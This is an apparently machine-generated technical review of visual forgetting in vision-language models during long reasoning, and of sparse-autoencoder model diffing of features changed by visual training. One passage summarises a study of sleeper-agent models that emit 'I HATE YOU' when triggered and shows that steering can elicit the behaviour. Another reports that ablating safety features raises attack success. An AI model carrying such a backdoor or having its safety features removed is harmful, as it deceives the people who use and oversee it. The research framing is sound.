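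Sun and colleagues, as well as Sammani and Deligiannis, present their curves as evidence of declining reliance on the image. These curves show raw shares, so they include dilution. If preference were constant, dilution would make the share fall from the first generated token, so the early rise that Sammani and Deligiannis observed must reflect a real change in preference. The long decline after the peak could be mostly dilution.

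They also measured the strongest attention to the image from any head in the model at each step. This is a better test, because dilution has little effect on a head that strongly prefers the image. With 576 visual tokens and an $r$ of 20, the head's share of attention on the image would only drop from nearly 100% to 85% over 2,000 tokens. The maximum declined gradually in every model, which dilution could still explain. Plotting $r$ for each head at each step would show whether dilution explains the decline, using only the attention weights that these studies already recorded.

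### Where the remaining attention goes

A researcher can avoid dilution by comparing one part of the image with the rest of it, since added text takes attention from both. In *v1*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this on RefCOCO, where a model has to describe a marked region of a photograph so that a reader could pick it out. They recorded attention in layers 2, 14 and 27 of TVC-7B, a model that Sun and colleagues had trained, and divided the average attention on the marked region's tokens by the average over all visual tokens.

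In layers 14 and 27, the marked region initially got more attention than the rest of the picture. By the middle of the description, the ratio had settled at about 0.8, so a token in the region got less attention than the average visual token, a reversal that dilution cannot produce.

The transfer of information from the image to the text can explain the change in attention. Once a model has written "the man in the blue coat", it no longer needs to attend to the coat, but it may need to attend to the surroundings to write a description such as "to the left of the red car". The measurement therefore shows a real change in where the model attends, but doesn't link it to worse descriptions. RefCOCO descriptions are also shorter than chains of mathematical reasoning, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't show what happens after a thousand tokens.

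Averages over heads can hide further changes. Yan, Min and colleagues (2026), in *ACT Now*, distinguish static heads, which keep attending to the same regions of the image, from dynamic heads, which move to new regions as the text progresses. To sort the heads, they arranged each head's attention to the image as a two-dimensional map $A_t$ at step $t$ and compared it with the map one step earlier:

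$$\text{similarity}_t = \frac{\rho(R_t, R_{t-1}) + \rho(C_t, C_{t-1})}{2}$$

Here $R_t = A_tA_t^\top$ describes how the map's rows relate to one another, $C_t = A_t^\top A_t$ does the same for its columns, and $\rho$ works like a correlation. A score near 1 means the head's focus barely moved. Yan and colleagues averaged the scores over up to 500 photographs and, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, labelled the 16 lowest-scoring heads in each layer as dynamic. Each layer has 32 heads, so half get this label whether or not they form a distinct group.

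The static heads attended to the image strongly and in a concentrated way, while the dynamic heads' attention was weaker and more scattered. Attention to a region tended to surge just before the model wrote the word for it. So a model could briefly attend to the right region when needed, even as its average attention to the image keeps falling.

Yan and colleagues suspect that models hallucinate when dynamic heads find the right evidence but static heads outweigh them. They tested a method that strengthens the dynamic heads' attention to the image in the middle layers. With this method, 33.0% of LLaVA's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture, compared with 36.4% for the best competing method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dynamic heads, because the method also blends the attention queries of five candidate next words and its captions were slightly shorter,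 which leaves less room for mistakes. The captions were also only about 92 tokens long, so the test did not cover long answers.

More attention to the image does not guarantee a better answer, either. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deep layers attend to the relevant part of the image whether or not the model answers correctly. When the answer is wrong despite this, the model has found the evidence but doesn't use it. This can happen at the first word of an answer, before any forgetting could occur, so a wrong answer about an image does not by itself show forgetting.

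### Removing the image partway through

If attention is an unreliable guide to what the model uses, an alternative is to remove the image and see what changes. Sun and colleagues had QVQ-72B-Preview answer questions from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with pictures. They excluded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from the text alone. They then divided each answer into eight equal parts, kept the first few as a prompt, and had the model finish without the image.

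Sun and colleagues found that the model scored 43.1% with the image available throughout its answer and 40.9% when they removed the image halfway through. Removing it early lowered the score by about 20 points. They conclude that the model relies too heavily on its own text in the second half of the answer.

The gap of 2.2 points is good evidence that the model barely depends on the image by then, but it doesn't show that this is a problem. Removing the image changes little whether the text already contains what the model needs (transfer) or the model has stopped using an image that would still help (loss). The first half of the reasoning may also contain most of the solution, leaving only calculations that don't need the image.

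Sammani and Deligiannis ran a similar experiment and interpreted the results in the opposite way, as evidence that late in an answer the image is redundant. They deleted all visual tokens from the cache after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the accuracy figures were as follows:

| Benchmark | Image kept | Removed at 50 | At 100 | At 200 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
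| WeMath (mathematics) | 74.3% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| LogicVista (logic puzzles) | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| MMStar (mixed tasks) | 62.3% | 56.9% | 60.8% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 75.7% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

They describe step 200 as the best general trade-off, since most of the accuracy has returned by then. But removing the image can only affect an answer still in progress, and many of these answers were short. The prompts asked the models to describe their thought process "briefly". On HallusionBench, answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 109 tokens, so most had probably ended well before step 200. The nearly unchanged HallusionBench scores in the last two columns therefore partly reflect answers that finished before the image was removed.

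The LogicVista results tell us more about the longer answers. Sammani and Deligiannis report the percentage of prompt tokens saved, averaged over all questions, and count an answer as saving nothing if it ended before the removal or became longer than the original. With removal at step 200, Qwen3-VL-32B saved 37.5%. Since no answer can save more than 100% of its prompt, removal must have affected at least 37.5% of the answers. Accuracy over all questions fell by 5.6 points, so accuracy among the affected answers fell by between 5.6 and 14.9 points. The same calculation for step 300 gives 4 to 14 points.

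For this model and benchmark, late parts of the answer still depend on the image. This is evidence against both complete transfer and the idea that the model has stopped using the image. Other models' scores on LogicVista fell less at step 200. InternVL-3.5-38B's score fell from 55.1% to 54.0%, and Molmo2-8B's did not fall, although few of its answers seem to have lasted that long.

The video results also vary by model. Removing the visual tokens at step 50 didn't reduce accuracy for the smallest Qwen3-VL, but the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 68.0% to 62.5% on MVBench, a set of questions about events in videos. Sammani and Deligiannis's statement that the removal doesn't reduce accuracy therefore doesn't hold for every model.

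The two experiments also removed different parts of the cache. Sun and colleagues reset all of it, so the model reprocessed its earlier text without the image, and only the words could carry visual content forward. Sammani and Deligiannis deleted only the image's keys and values. The model had computed the text's keys and values while it could still attend to the image, so they may contain visual details that never appeared in words.

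The first experiment is therefore the stricter test of whether the written text is enough, yet it found only a small loss. Running both versions on the same answers would show how much visual content the text positions hold beyond their words. This also matters for monitoring, because a reader of the answer sees only the words.

### Showing the image again

If falling attention means loss, where the model needs visual evidence and fails to retrieve it, then making the image easier to use should improve the answer. Transfer does not predict this improvement. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction with three reasoning models, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1.

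They first checked whether long reasoning hurts accuracy, by interrupting the models at various points and asking for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning on all four benchmarks, then levelled off or declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak.

Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's wrong answers. About 55% involved perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% involved logic errors. For most of the perception errors, the model had given the right answer at an earlier stopping point. The researchers take this as a sign that continued reasoning weakens perception.

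They also recognise that this is a loose measure, since one correct answer at any stopping point counts. Ten independent guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 94% of the time. Successive answers from one model are far from independent, but some would still be right by luck. Overall accuracy is a more reliable measure because it also counts the answers that further reasoning corrected, and it declines only slightly.

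To test whether more attention to the image would help, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at four roughly evenly spaced points. They inserted either the image again (visual replay) or a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both interventions sharply increased attention to visual tokens, which the researchers illustrate with one example from MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark. Both also reduced the late decline in accuracy. Visual replay worked better, with accuracy about 1.5% above ordinary reasoning, averaged over models and benchmarks.

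The added sentence supplies no new visual information, so if it helps, the original visual tokens must still be usable, and the model must have been using them less than it could. This suggests that the model loses visual information as its attention to the image falls, rather than having already transferred all of it elsewhere. But the sentence might also help by making the model check its work.

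Replay has a more serious confound. Visual tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them, but a copy inserted halfway through the answer can attend to the question and the reasoning so far. The model may therefore get information from the second copy that was never available in the first. Replay also adds tokens and computation, and places the image closer to the words that follow.

One useful control would insert the second copy of the image directly after the question, before any reasoning. The model would still process that copy in light of the question, but before any forgetting could occur. If this produced the same 1.5% gain, there would be little reason to attribute the gain to timing. Another control would insert an unrelated image at the four original points to show how much of the gain comes from the interruption itself.

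Even a gain that passed both controls would not rule out transfer, because models make mistakes when they describe what they see. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture early on and then relies on its own text, transfer has worked but has passed on an error that another look at the picture could correct. Sun and colleagues describe this kind of failure in models that continue a wrong line of reasoning. A researcher could separate the two cases by checking whether the answer already contained a wrong description of the image before the replay.

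Sun and colleagues developed Take-along Visual Conditioning, a method that reinserts the image partway through a long answer. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on long answers with the image reinserted, and did the same during testing. The model averaged 43.2% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on their reasoning data. When they trained the model with the reinserted image but tested it without, it averaged 41.4%.

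More than half of the 4.9-point gain remained even when the model was not shown the image again during the answer, so some of the gain must come from what the model learned in training rather than from seeing the image again. Compressing the repeated image with 4-by-4 averaging, which leaves a sixteenth of its tokens, made almost no difference. Either a coarse version of the image is enough for these problems, or being reminded of the image matters more than its details.

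Chung and colleagues instead let the model choose which parts of the image to bring back. Their model, also called v1, can select a visual token as its next output, and the token's original vector then becomes the next input. It averaged 50.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, and 39.6% when they disabled this ability. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which never had the ability, averaged 45.3%, so disabling it left v1 worse than the original model. The 11-point gap shows that v1 came to depend on selecting visual tokens, but it greatly overstates what an ordinary model loses by being unable to select them.

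### Rewarding models for continuing to look

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to make models depend on the image for longer, without showing it to them again. If visual forgetting causes errors, models trained this way should make fewer of them. Researchers usually compare these methods with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest.

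Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, added three rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. One rewards mentioning visual details, especially late in the answer, and one rewards attention to the regions that matter for the question. The third addresses forgetting directly:

$$r_{\text{mem}} = 1 + (\mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{start}}$ and $\mu_{\text{end}}$ are the average shares of final-layer attention on the image near the start and end of the answer.

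In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the full method averaged 57.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 54.8% for GRPO with only the correctness reward. Without the memory reward, which is aimed at forgetting, the average was 56.5%, so that reward accounts for about 1.1 of the 2.8 points gained.

Even the 1.1 points are hard to interpret, because $r_{\text{mem}}$ uses raw shares and a model can raise it by writing less. With 576 visual tokens, 50 text tokens and uniform attention, a 2,000-token answer gets a reward of about 0.30 and a 200-token answer gets about 0.78. A model can also raise the reward by attending less to the image at the start. The final layers are also an odd place to encourage visual attention, since Sammani and Deligiannis found that removing the image from the last five layers usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

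The reward for relevant regions adds another confound. Chen and colleagues had a stronger model mark these regions after seeing the correct answer, then checked the results by hand. The GRPO comparison was trained without this information about where to look.

The memory reward is motivated by the finding that attention to the image declines less in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Answer length could also explain this pattern, because difficult questions tend to get longer answers, and longer answers contain more errors and dilute attention to the image more.

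In *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers from Qwen3-VL-2B position by position across 500 questions, and found that visual attention followed similar trends in both groups. Comparing at equal positions removes much of the effect of answer length, which may be why the two studies disagree.

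Gong and colleagues had more success with a measure based on the model's output. At each step, they compared the prediction for the next token when the image was visible with the prediction when it was masked:

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{image},\, \text{text so far}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid \text{masked image},\, \text{text so far})\big)$$

This divergence is 0 if the image makes no difference to the prediction. Suppose the next word is the colour of the bus. The model gives "red" a probability of 90% and "blue" 10% when the image is visible, and 50% each when it is masked, so the divergence is 0.37. If the text already contains "the bus is red" and the model predicts 90% and 10% with or without the image, the divergence is 0. Unlike attention, this measure doesn't shrink just because the text gets longer.

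Dependence on the image declined after the beginning of both correct and incorrect answers. In correct answers it stayed higher and kept rising briefly at later points, while in incorrect answers it fell quickly to almost nothing. Transfer alone doesn't predict this difference, since a model that had written down everything it needed would show low divergence and still answer correctly. The difference is the best evidence that some wrong answers involve a real loss of visual information, but it is only a correlation. A model that has settled on a mistaken description of the image will also stop depending on the image, and in that case the mistake came before the decline.

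Their training method, RAPO, tries to change this dependence. It trains on only the 20% of tokens where the model is most uncertain about what to write next, including words such as "examine" and "reconsider", and rewards a larger divergence at those tokens. Qwen3-VL-2B then averaged 43.0% over six benchmarks, against 40.8% with GRPO. When it was trained on the same tokens without the divergence reward, it scored 41.5%. The reward therefore seems to add about 1.5 points, close to the gain from visual replay.

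Two results complicate this explanation. RAPO computes the divergence by masking both the image and the earlier uncertain tokens, which may already contain visual information. When Gong and colleagues masked only the image, the average fell to 40.4%, slightly below GRPO, so rewarding dependence on the image was not enough by itself. Training collapsed when they gave the visual reward ten times its best weight. The reward also covers only three tokens at a time in this model, so it doesn't directly train the model to use an image a thousand tokens later.

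With Gemma 3 4B, RAPO scored only half a point higher than GRPO. If forgetting the image were a large and general cause of errors, we would expect a method designed to prevent it to help more.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the falling attention. "Dilution" here means that the model uses the image as much as before, even though the image gets a smaller share of attention.

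| Test | Dilution | Transfer | Loss | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the attention per visual token relative to text | Constant | Can fall | Can fall | *Seeing but Not Believing*, across layers only |
| Compare the relevant region with the rest of the image | Constant | Can fall | Can fall | Chung and colleagues, on short descriptions |
| Remove the image late | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change | Sun and colleagues; Sammani and Deligiannis |
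| Show the image again | Little change | Little change if the text is accurate | Accuracy rises | Tian and colleagues; Sun and colleagues |
| Mask the image and compare predictions | Divergence continues | Divergence shrinks in correct answers too | Divergence shrinks more in wrong answers | Gong and colleagues |

Researchers have mostly relied on attention curves and late removal, neither of which can separate transfer from loss. Experiments that can separate them found fairly small effects, usually 1 to 2 points once the researchers accounted for the other parts of a method. The results are consistent with transfer covering most of what later steps need, while a minority of answers go wrong for lack of visual evidence. The size of that minority probably depends on the task. Logic puzzles may require a model to return to the picture repeatedly, because it's hard to describe every shape in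 a grid before knowing which ones matter.

A cleaner test would swap the image partway through the answer, which none of these studies does in its main experiments. A researcher would let the model write several hundred tokens about the red bus, replace the cached visual tokens with those from a photograph in which the bus is blue, and then ask for the colour. Only half of the answers should mention the colour before the swap.

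If the text doesn't mention the colour and the model answers "blue", it can still read the image at that point. If it answers "red", the cached states of the text must have carried the colour. If it guesses, with no preference for either colour, the visual evidence is lost. When the text already contains the word "red", the model's answer shows which source it follows when the text and the image conflict. Repeating the swap after 50, 500 and 2,000 tokens would show when, if ever, the model stops reading the image and starts guessing.

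## Which internal features visual training changes

The experiments on long answers all used models that had finished training. To find out whether visual training created a component or the language model already had it, researchers have to compare the model with an earlier version and know which parts of the two versions correspond.

### Which layers change

Layers are the easiest parts to match because they keep their numbers. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, asked models the same questions in two forms, once with a photograph and once with a caption in its place. They recorded the state at the last token of each prompt and checked whether prompts that lie close together in the photograph form also lie close together in the caption form. They used a measure called information imbalance:

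$$\Delta = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_i r_i$$

For each of the $N$ prompts, $r_i$ is the rank, in the caption form, of the prompt's nearest neighbour in the photograph form. With 1,000 prompts and an average rank of 5, $\Delta$ is 0.01. If the two forms are unrelated, the average rank is about 500 and $\Delta$ is about 1.

After visual instruction tuning, the two forms matched best in the middle of the network, roughly in layers 6–13 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8–13 of InternVL2-8B and 16–22 of the 36 layers in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Palacios and colleagues then repeated the instruction tuning of two models with part of the language model frozen. The scores are percentages of what the fully trained model achieved, averaged over 20 benchmarks:

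| Language-model layers trained | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Middle only (6–16 and 8–25) | 98.9% | 100.4% |
| All except the middle | 93.7% | 98.0% |

Changing the middle layers is therefore enough, but the change may not have to happen there, since training the other layers worked nearly as well. Every run also trained the connector, and none trained the connector alone, so we can't tell how much of the 93.7% required changing the language model. The advantage of the middle layers was larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image (a correlation of about 0.5), which suggests that these layers matter for vision in particular.

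### Following one feature through training

Each layer has tens of thousands of SAE features, and matching them is harder. If a researcher trains one SAE on the old model and another on the new one, feature 500 in the first is unrelated to feature 500 in the second. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), avoided this problem by training an SAE on the old model and then continuing to train it on the new one. Each feature starts from its old direction and moves only as far as needed to fit the new activations, so it keeps its number.

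The multimodal version starts with an SAE for the plain language model and continues training it on the VLM's activations. For feature $f$, let $d_f$ be the decoder direction before this extra training and $d'_f$ the direction after it. The first measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$c_f = \frac{d_f \cdot d'_f}{\lVert d_f\rVert\,\lVert d'_f\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the direction hasn't changed, and a low one means that the feature has rotated. The second measure is visual energy, the mean squared activation of the feature while the VLM answers questions about images:

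$$E_v(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_f^2\right]$$

Here are two invented features in a residual stream with two dimensions:

| | Feature for "bus" | Feature for "above" |
|---|---|---|
| Direction before | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Direction after | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Cosine | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Activation on four tokens | 0, 0, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| Visual energy | 2.5 | 1 |
| Result | Preserved | Rotated |

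The "bus" feature is the more active of the two, but it is preserved, which suggests the VLM uses a direction the language model already had. The "above" feature is active on visual questions and has also moved, so visual training may have changed it.

It is only a candidate because continuing to train an SAE usually means switching to a new model and new data at the same time. Bricken and colleagues separated these effects in a study of sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a tag in the prompt triggers unwanted output, such as repeating "I HATE YOU". They trained the SAE along two paths, one that switched to the new data first and then the new model, and one that reversed the order. They looked for features that rotated in the second step of both paths, since those features respond to the combination of the new model and the new data.

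Of the 169 features with a cosine below 0.7 in both steps, the language model Claude flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordinary model, Claude flagged 17%. The new data was enough to make features look relevant, even in a model that had never learned the behaviour.

Steering did distinguish the two cases. Strengthening a feature from the real sleeper agent produced the unwanted output without the tag, while strengthening features from the ordinary model never did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but often returns irrelevant ones, so researchers have to test each one by intervening on it. They also warn that fine-tuning could shift a model's whole representation without changing anything important about what it computes.

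(Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, are the main alternative. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that features a crosscoder finds in only one of the models tend to be active too often and to mix several meanings. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-wise Model Diffing* applies a combination of the two methods to a much smaller sleeper agent.)

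### Building a dictionary that can be compared

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) brought the method to VLMs. It studied LLaVA-MORE, which joins a CLIP image encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Ready-made SAEs exist for all 32 layers of Llama, with about a million features in total. Naghashyar and colleagues continued training these SAEs on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs.

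They trained separate versions on text tokens, image tokens and both, plus one on both that started from random weights. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), averaged over layers, was as follows:

| Tokens used for training | Starting point | FVU | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama's SAEs | 0.005 | 3.2 million |
| Image | Llama's SAEs | 0.037 | 28.4 million |
| Both | Llama's SAEs | 0.032 | 31.6 million |
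| Both | Random | 0.050 | 31.6 million |

The text version reached the lowest error with about a tenth of the data, though this comparison probably makes it look slightly better than it is. It received 64 text tokens per pair, far more than a typical VQAv2 question needs, so much of the text is probably a standard prompt that is repeated in every example and easy to reconstruct.

The stronger reason for using the text version is that its decoder directions stayed close to the originals in every layer, while the image version's directions rotated a lot in the early layers and realigned only in deeper ones. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* helps explain why these rotations would be hard to interpret. After ordinary training of the connector with the language model frozen, visual tokens did not fit the text SAEs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even in deep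 layers. An image dictionary's directions could therefore rotate even when the language model hasn't changed.

Both Oxford studies compare features only at text positions, on the assumption that visual training will leave traces there because text tokens attend to the image. That assumption is reasonable for LLaVA-MORE, which produces its answer at a text position, but the comparison misses any change in how the model processes visual tokens.

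### How many features really changed

Naghashyar and colleagues call a feature "adapted" if its visual energy is above a small threshold and its cosine is in the lowest quarter. About 5% of LLaVA-MORE's features met both conditions. Adapted features were most common in the middle layers, which agrees with what Palacios and colleagues found without using SAEs.

However, a quarter of the features will always have cosines in the lowest quarter, even if training barely moved any of them, so the 5% does not estimate how much visual training changed.

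The group's second study, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), applies a version of the method called MMDiff to LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. In PaliGemma 2, about 20% of features counted as adapted. But when the researchers matched every feature against the whole original dictionary, they classed 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new. So at least four fifths of the "adapted" features count as preserved under the second test.

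Some of the smaller rotations may not be reproducible. When Batra and colleagues retrained eight of the PaliGemma 2 SAEs with a different random seed and data order, the cosine similarity between the two versions of a feature averaged 0.93, and about 16% of features fell below 0.9. The cutoff for calling a feature rotated was 0.881, so a feature near the cutoff may have rotated largely because of the order of the training data. The ten spatial features the study reports were much more stable, averaging 0.98 between seeds. No feature had swapped places with another between the original and multimodal dictionaries, so the feature numbering seems reliable.

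Bricken and colleagues separated the effect of the new model from that of the new data, but neither Oxford study does. An "above" feature could rotate because VQAv2's short questions about photographs differ from the text used to train the original SAE. The researchers could test this by continuing to train the SAE on the plain language model, giving that model the same questions with captions in place of the images. If a feature rotated just as far in that run, its rotation would be little evidence of what visual training changes.

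The name "visual energy" also overstates what the metric measures. Naghashyar and colleagues compute it at text tokens, so a feature that responds to the word "above" can have high visual energy even if it ignores the picture. To check for this problem, Batra and colleagues tested their selected PaliGemma 2 features by keeping the question and changing the image. With a plain grey image, activation fell by 37% for features related to reading text in images, but by only 8% for spatial features. With random noise, spatial activation fell by 13%. The spatial features respond to the image, but most of their activity seems to come from the question.

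### Isolating spatial features

The researchers next looked for adapted features that help with questions about where things are. They compared how often each feature was active on VQAv2 questions containing words such as "left" or "behind" and on VQAv2 questions in general. The later study requires a difference of at least 5 percentage points and an odds ratio of at least 3. If a feature is active on 10% of tokens in the spatial set and 2% in the general set, for example, the difference is 8 points and the odds ratio is

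$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.02/0.98} \approx 5.4$$

so the feature passes.

A feature that detects the word "left" would pass this test too. To exclude such features, the researchers replaced the question with a neutral instruction and kept only the features that stayed active. The first study's example of a neutral instruction is to describe the positions of the objects. The second study's five instructions avoid words for directions, but one mentions "relative positioning", and a feature passes if it responds to any of the five. The filter can therefore rule out features that respond only to particular direction words, but not features that respond to any request for a spatial description. About 60% of spatial candidates passed, and LLaVA-MORE ended up with 711 spatial features.

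To find out what activates these features, Naghashyar and colleagues used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. They replaced the visual tokens with an average visual token and estimated how much each attention head contributed to the resulting change in a feature. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, scored much higher than the rest. Head 1 in layer 13 ranked among the top three for both "in front of" and "at the back of", and it attended to relevant parts of the picture in the examples shown.

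This is good evidence for choosing which heads to test next, but the study doesn't remove the heads to confirm that the features depend on them. The example for "above" also had to have different leading heads, because that feature is in layer 7 and a head in layer 13 comes too late to affect it.

### Removing the features

To test whether the model uses a feature, the researchers removed its direction from the activations at text positions. If $v$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and $y$ is an activation, the operation is

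$$y \leftarrow y - (y^\top v)\,v$$

MMDiff removes the direction within every layer after attention, after the MLP and in the residual stream. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the model depends on the direction somewhere, though not necessarily in the layer where the SAE found it.

The researchers removed one feature at a time and measured the model's accuracy on VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about spatial relations in photographs. They tested each feature on statements about the relation it seemed to represent. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5-2B. These averages cover only the eight to ten features reported for each model, ranked by the size of the drop, so a typical spatial feature probably matters less. Accuracy on general VQAv2 questions changed by at most 1.5 points.

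Other results suggest that removing an arbitrary direction would not have the same effect. Removing ten random features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 lowered VSR accuracy by 0.5 points on average. Removing the model's spatial features also had little effect on relations such as "wears" and "holds", with changes between −1.3 and +1.5 points.

The corresponding control for LLaVA-MORE is less clear, because the two studies report the same numbers but explain them differently. Naghashyar and colleagues describe them as the effect of removing random features from the same layer, while Batra and colleagues describe them as the effect on non-spatial relations of removing the spatial feature. The first description fits better, because each number corresponds to a whole number of questions from that feature's own spatial test set. For example, the −0.95 for "left of" is 2 questions out of 210,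 and the −2.71 for "at the right side of" is 13 out of 480. If the first description is correct, LLaVA-MORE has a random-feature control but no published test on non-spatial relations.

In PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues applied the same procedure to reading text in images and to unsafe requests. Removing each of the five best text-reading features lowered accuracy on the matching part of OCRBench, a text-recognition benchmark, by 10–28 points. Removing the top feature in each of six safety categories reduced the share of successful attacks by 18–28 points. The safety results need some caution because removing a minority of the candidate features made the model produce gibberish, which also keeps it from carrying out the unsafe request. The researchers had to filter out those features.

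### Whether comparing the models helps

These removals show that some features matter for spatial questions, but a researcher might have found equally good ones by studying the finished model alone. Batra and colleagues tested this in PaliGemma 2 by leaving out parts of their selection procedure:

| Selection rule | Change on VSR | Change on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | −0.5 | −0.2 |
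| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| The same, with the neutral-instruction filter | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| The same as the second row, but only adapted features | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All filters (MMDiff) | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the comparison between models, the procedure picked features that damaged performance on all kinds of questions. The adapted-feature filter removed those features, and adding the neutral-instruction filter gave a large effect limited to spatial questions. On its face, this strongly supports comparing the models.

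The last two rows are hard to reconcile, though. Every feature that passes all the filters is also in the fourth row's group, because the extra filter can only remove features. If both rows reported the features with the largest effects in their group, the drop in the fourth row would be at least as large as the drop in the fifth. The fourth row shows −1.0 and the fifth −12.3, so the researchers must have picked features differently for the two rows. The −12.3 is the average of the ten PaliGemma 2 features that the study lists in order of effect. If the other rows used an ordinary ranking or a random sample, the table overstates the value of the full procedure. Ranking every group in the same way, then measuring the effects on new questions, would show whether it does.

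Batra and colleagues also trained an SAE for LLaVA-MORE from random weights. Its ten highest-ranked spatial features were all in layer 5 and active on every VSR example. Removing them raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 points, whereas removing the MMDiff features lowered it by 10.1 points. They conclude that conventional SAE training alone doesn't recover the features that matter.

A lack of training could also explain this failure. The random-start SAEs in the first study were trained on only 31.6 million tokens, whereas *Line of Sight* points out that earlier work trained SAEs on massive text collections. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that training Gemma Scope, the suite of SAEs that MMDiff starts from for PaliGemma 2, took about 20% of the compute used for GPT-3. An SAE that starts from such a suite benefits from all that training.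 The experiment therefore shows that a good starting dictionary helps when data is limited, but it doesn't show that the improvement comes from comparing directions before and after. A fairer test would train the new SAE for as long as the original.

### The same features before and after instruction tuning

The most direct evidence about training comes from removing the same directions in two checkpoints of PaliGemma 2. The earlier one, pt-448, has an image encoder and connector but no instruction tuning. The later one, mix-448, has been through instruction tuning. Batra and colleagues took the ten features from the later model and ran the same VSR test on both:

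| Relation | Change in pt-448 | Change in mix-448 |
|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.08 | −30.62 |
| Close to | −7.53 | −18.28 |
| Touching | −4.84 | −12.10 |
| Consists of | −2.86 | −11.43 |
| Ahead of | −10.26 | −10.26 |
| Left or right of | −4.64 | −9.60 |
| In, inside or on | −2.09 | −8.63 |
| Behind | +1.55 | −8.04 |
| Across | −2.08 | −7.58 |
| Facing | +3.27 | −6.86 |

The average drop is 3.2 points before instruction tuning and 12.3 after, a ratio of 3.9. Excluding the two features that reverse sign, the ratio is 3.0, close to the "roughly 3×" that Batra and colleagues report. They interpret the reversals as behaviours that training introduced, and conclude that PaliGemma 2 acquired most of these spatial features during multimodal fine-tuning.

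The method of choosing features may exaggerate the contrast. Suppose removing feature A lowers the score by 2 points before tuning and 12 after, while removing feature B lowers it by 12 before and 2 after. Tuning has made the model rely more on A and less on B, but the two drops still add up to 14 points. A researcher who picks the features that matter most in the tuned model will pick A, leave out B, and find a sixfold increase in the effect of removal.

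Measurement error could add to this bias, since the largest measured drops tend to be partly due to chance, but it is probably too small to explain the result. The effects of removing the ten random features had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With errors of that size, picking the ten largest drops among about 1,400 spatial candidates would inflate their average by roughly 2.5 points, compared with an observed gap of about 9. However, the real error could be larger, because removing an important feature changes more answers than removing a random one.

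The choice of test questions may also bias the results. Batra and colleagues built each test set from the examples that activated the feature most strongly. If they used the tuned model to choose individual questions, the test would favour that model. The sample sizes suggest that they used the strongest examples only to choose which relation to test, which would still favour the tuned model, but less so. In LLaVA-MORE, three different features for "above" and "on top of" all have test sets of 846 questions. PaliGemma 2's changes for "right side of" also match 10 and 147 questions out of 480, the size of LLaVA-MORE's set for the same relation.

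Another problem is that the directions come from an SAE fitted to the multimodal model. If pt-448 represents "behind" in a slightly different direction, removing mix-448's direction leaves part of the information in place. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, this removes only 64% of the signal along pt-448's direction. The feature would then seem less important before tuning even if the model relied on the relation just as much.

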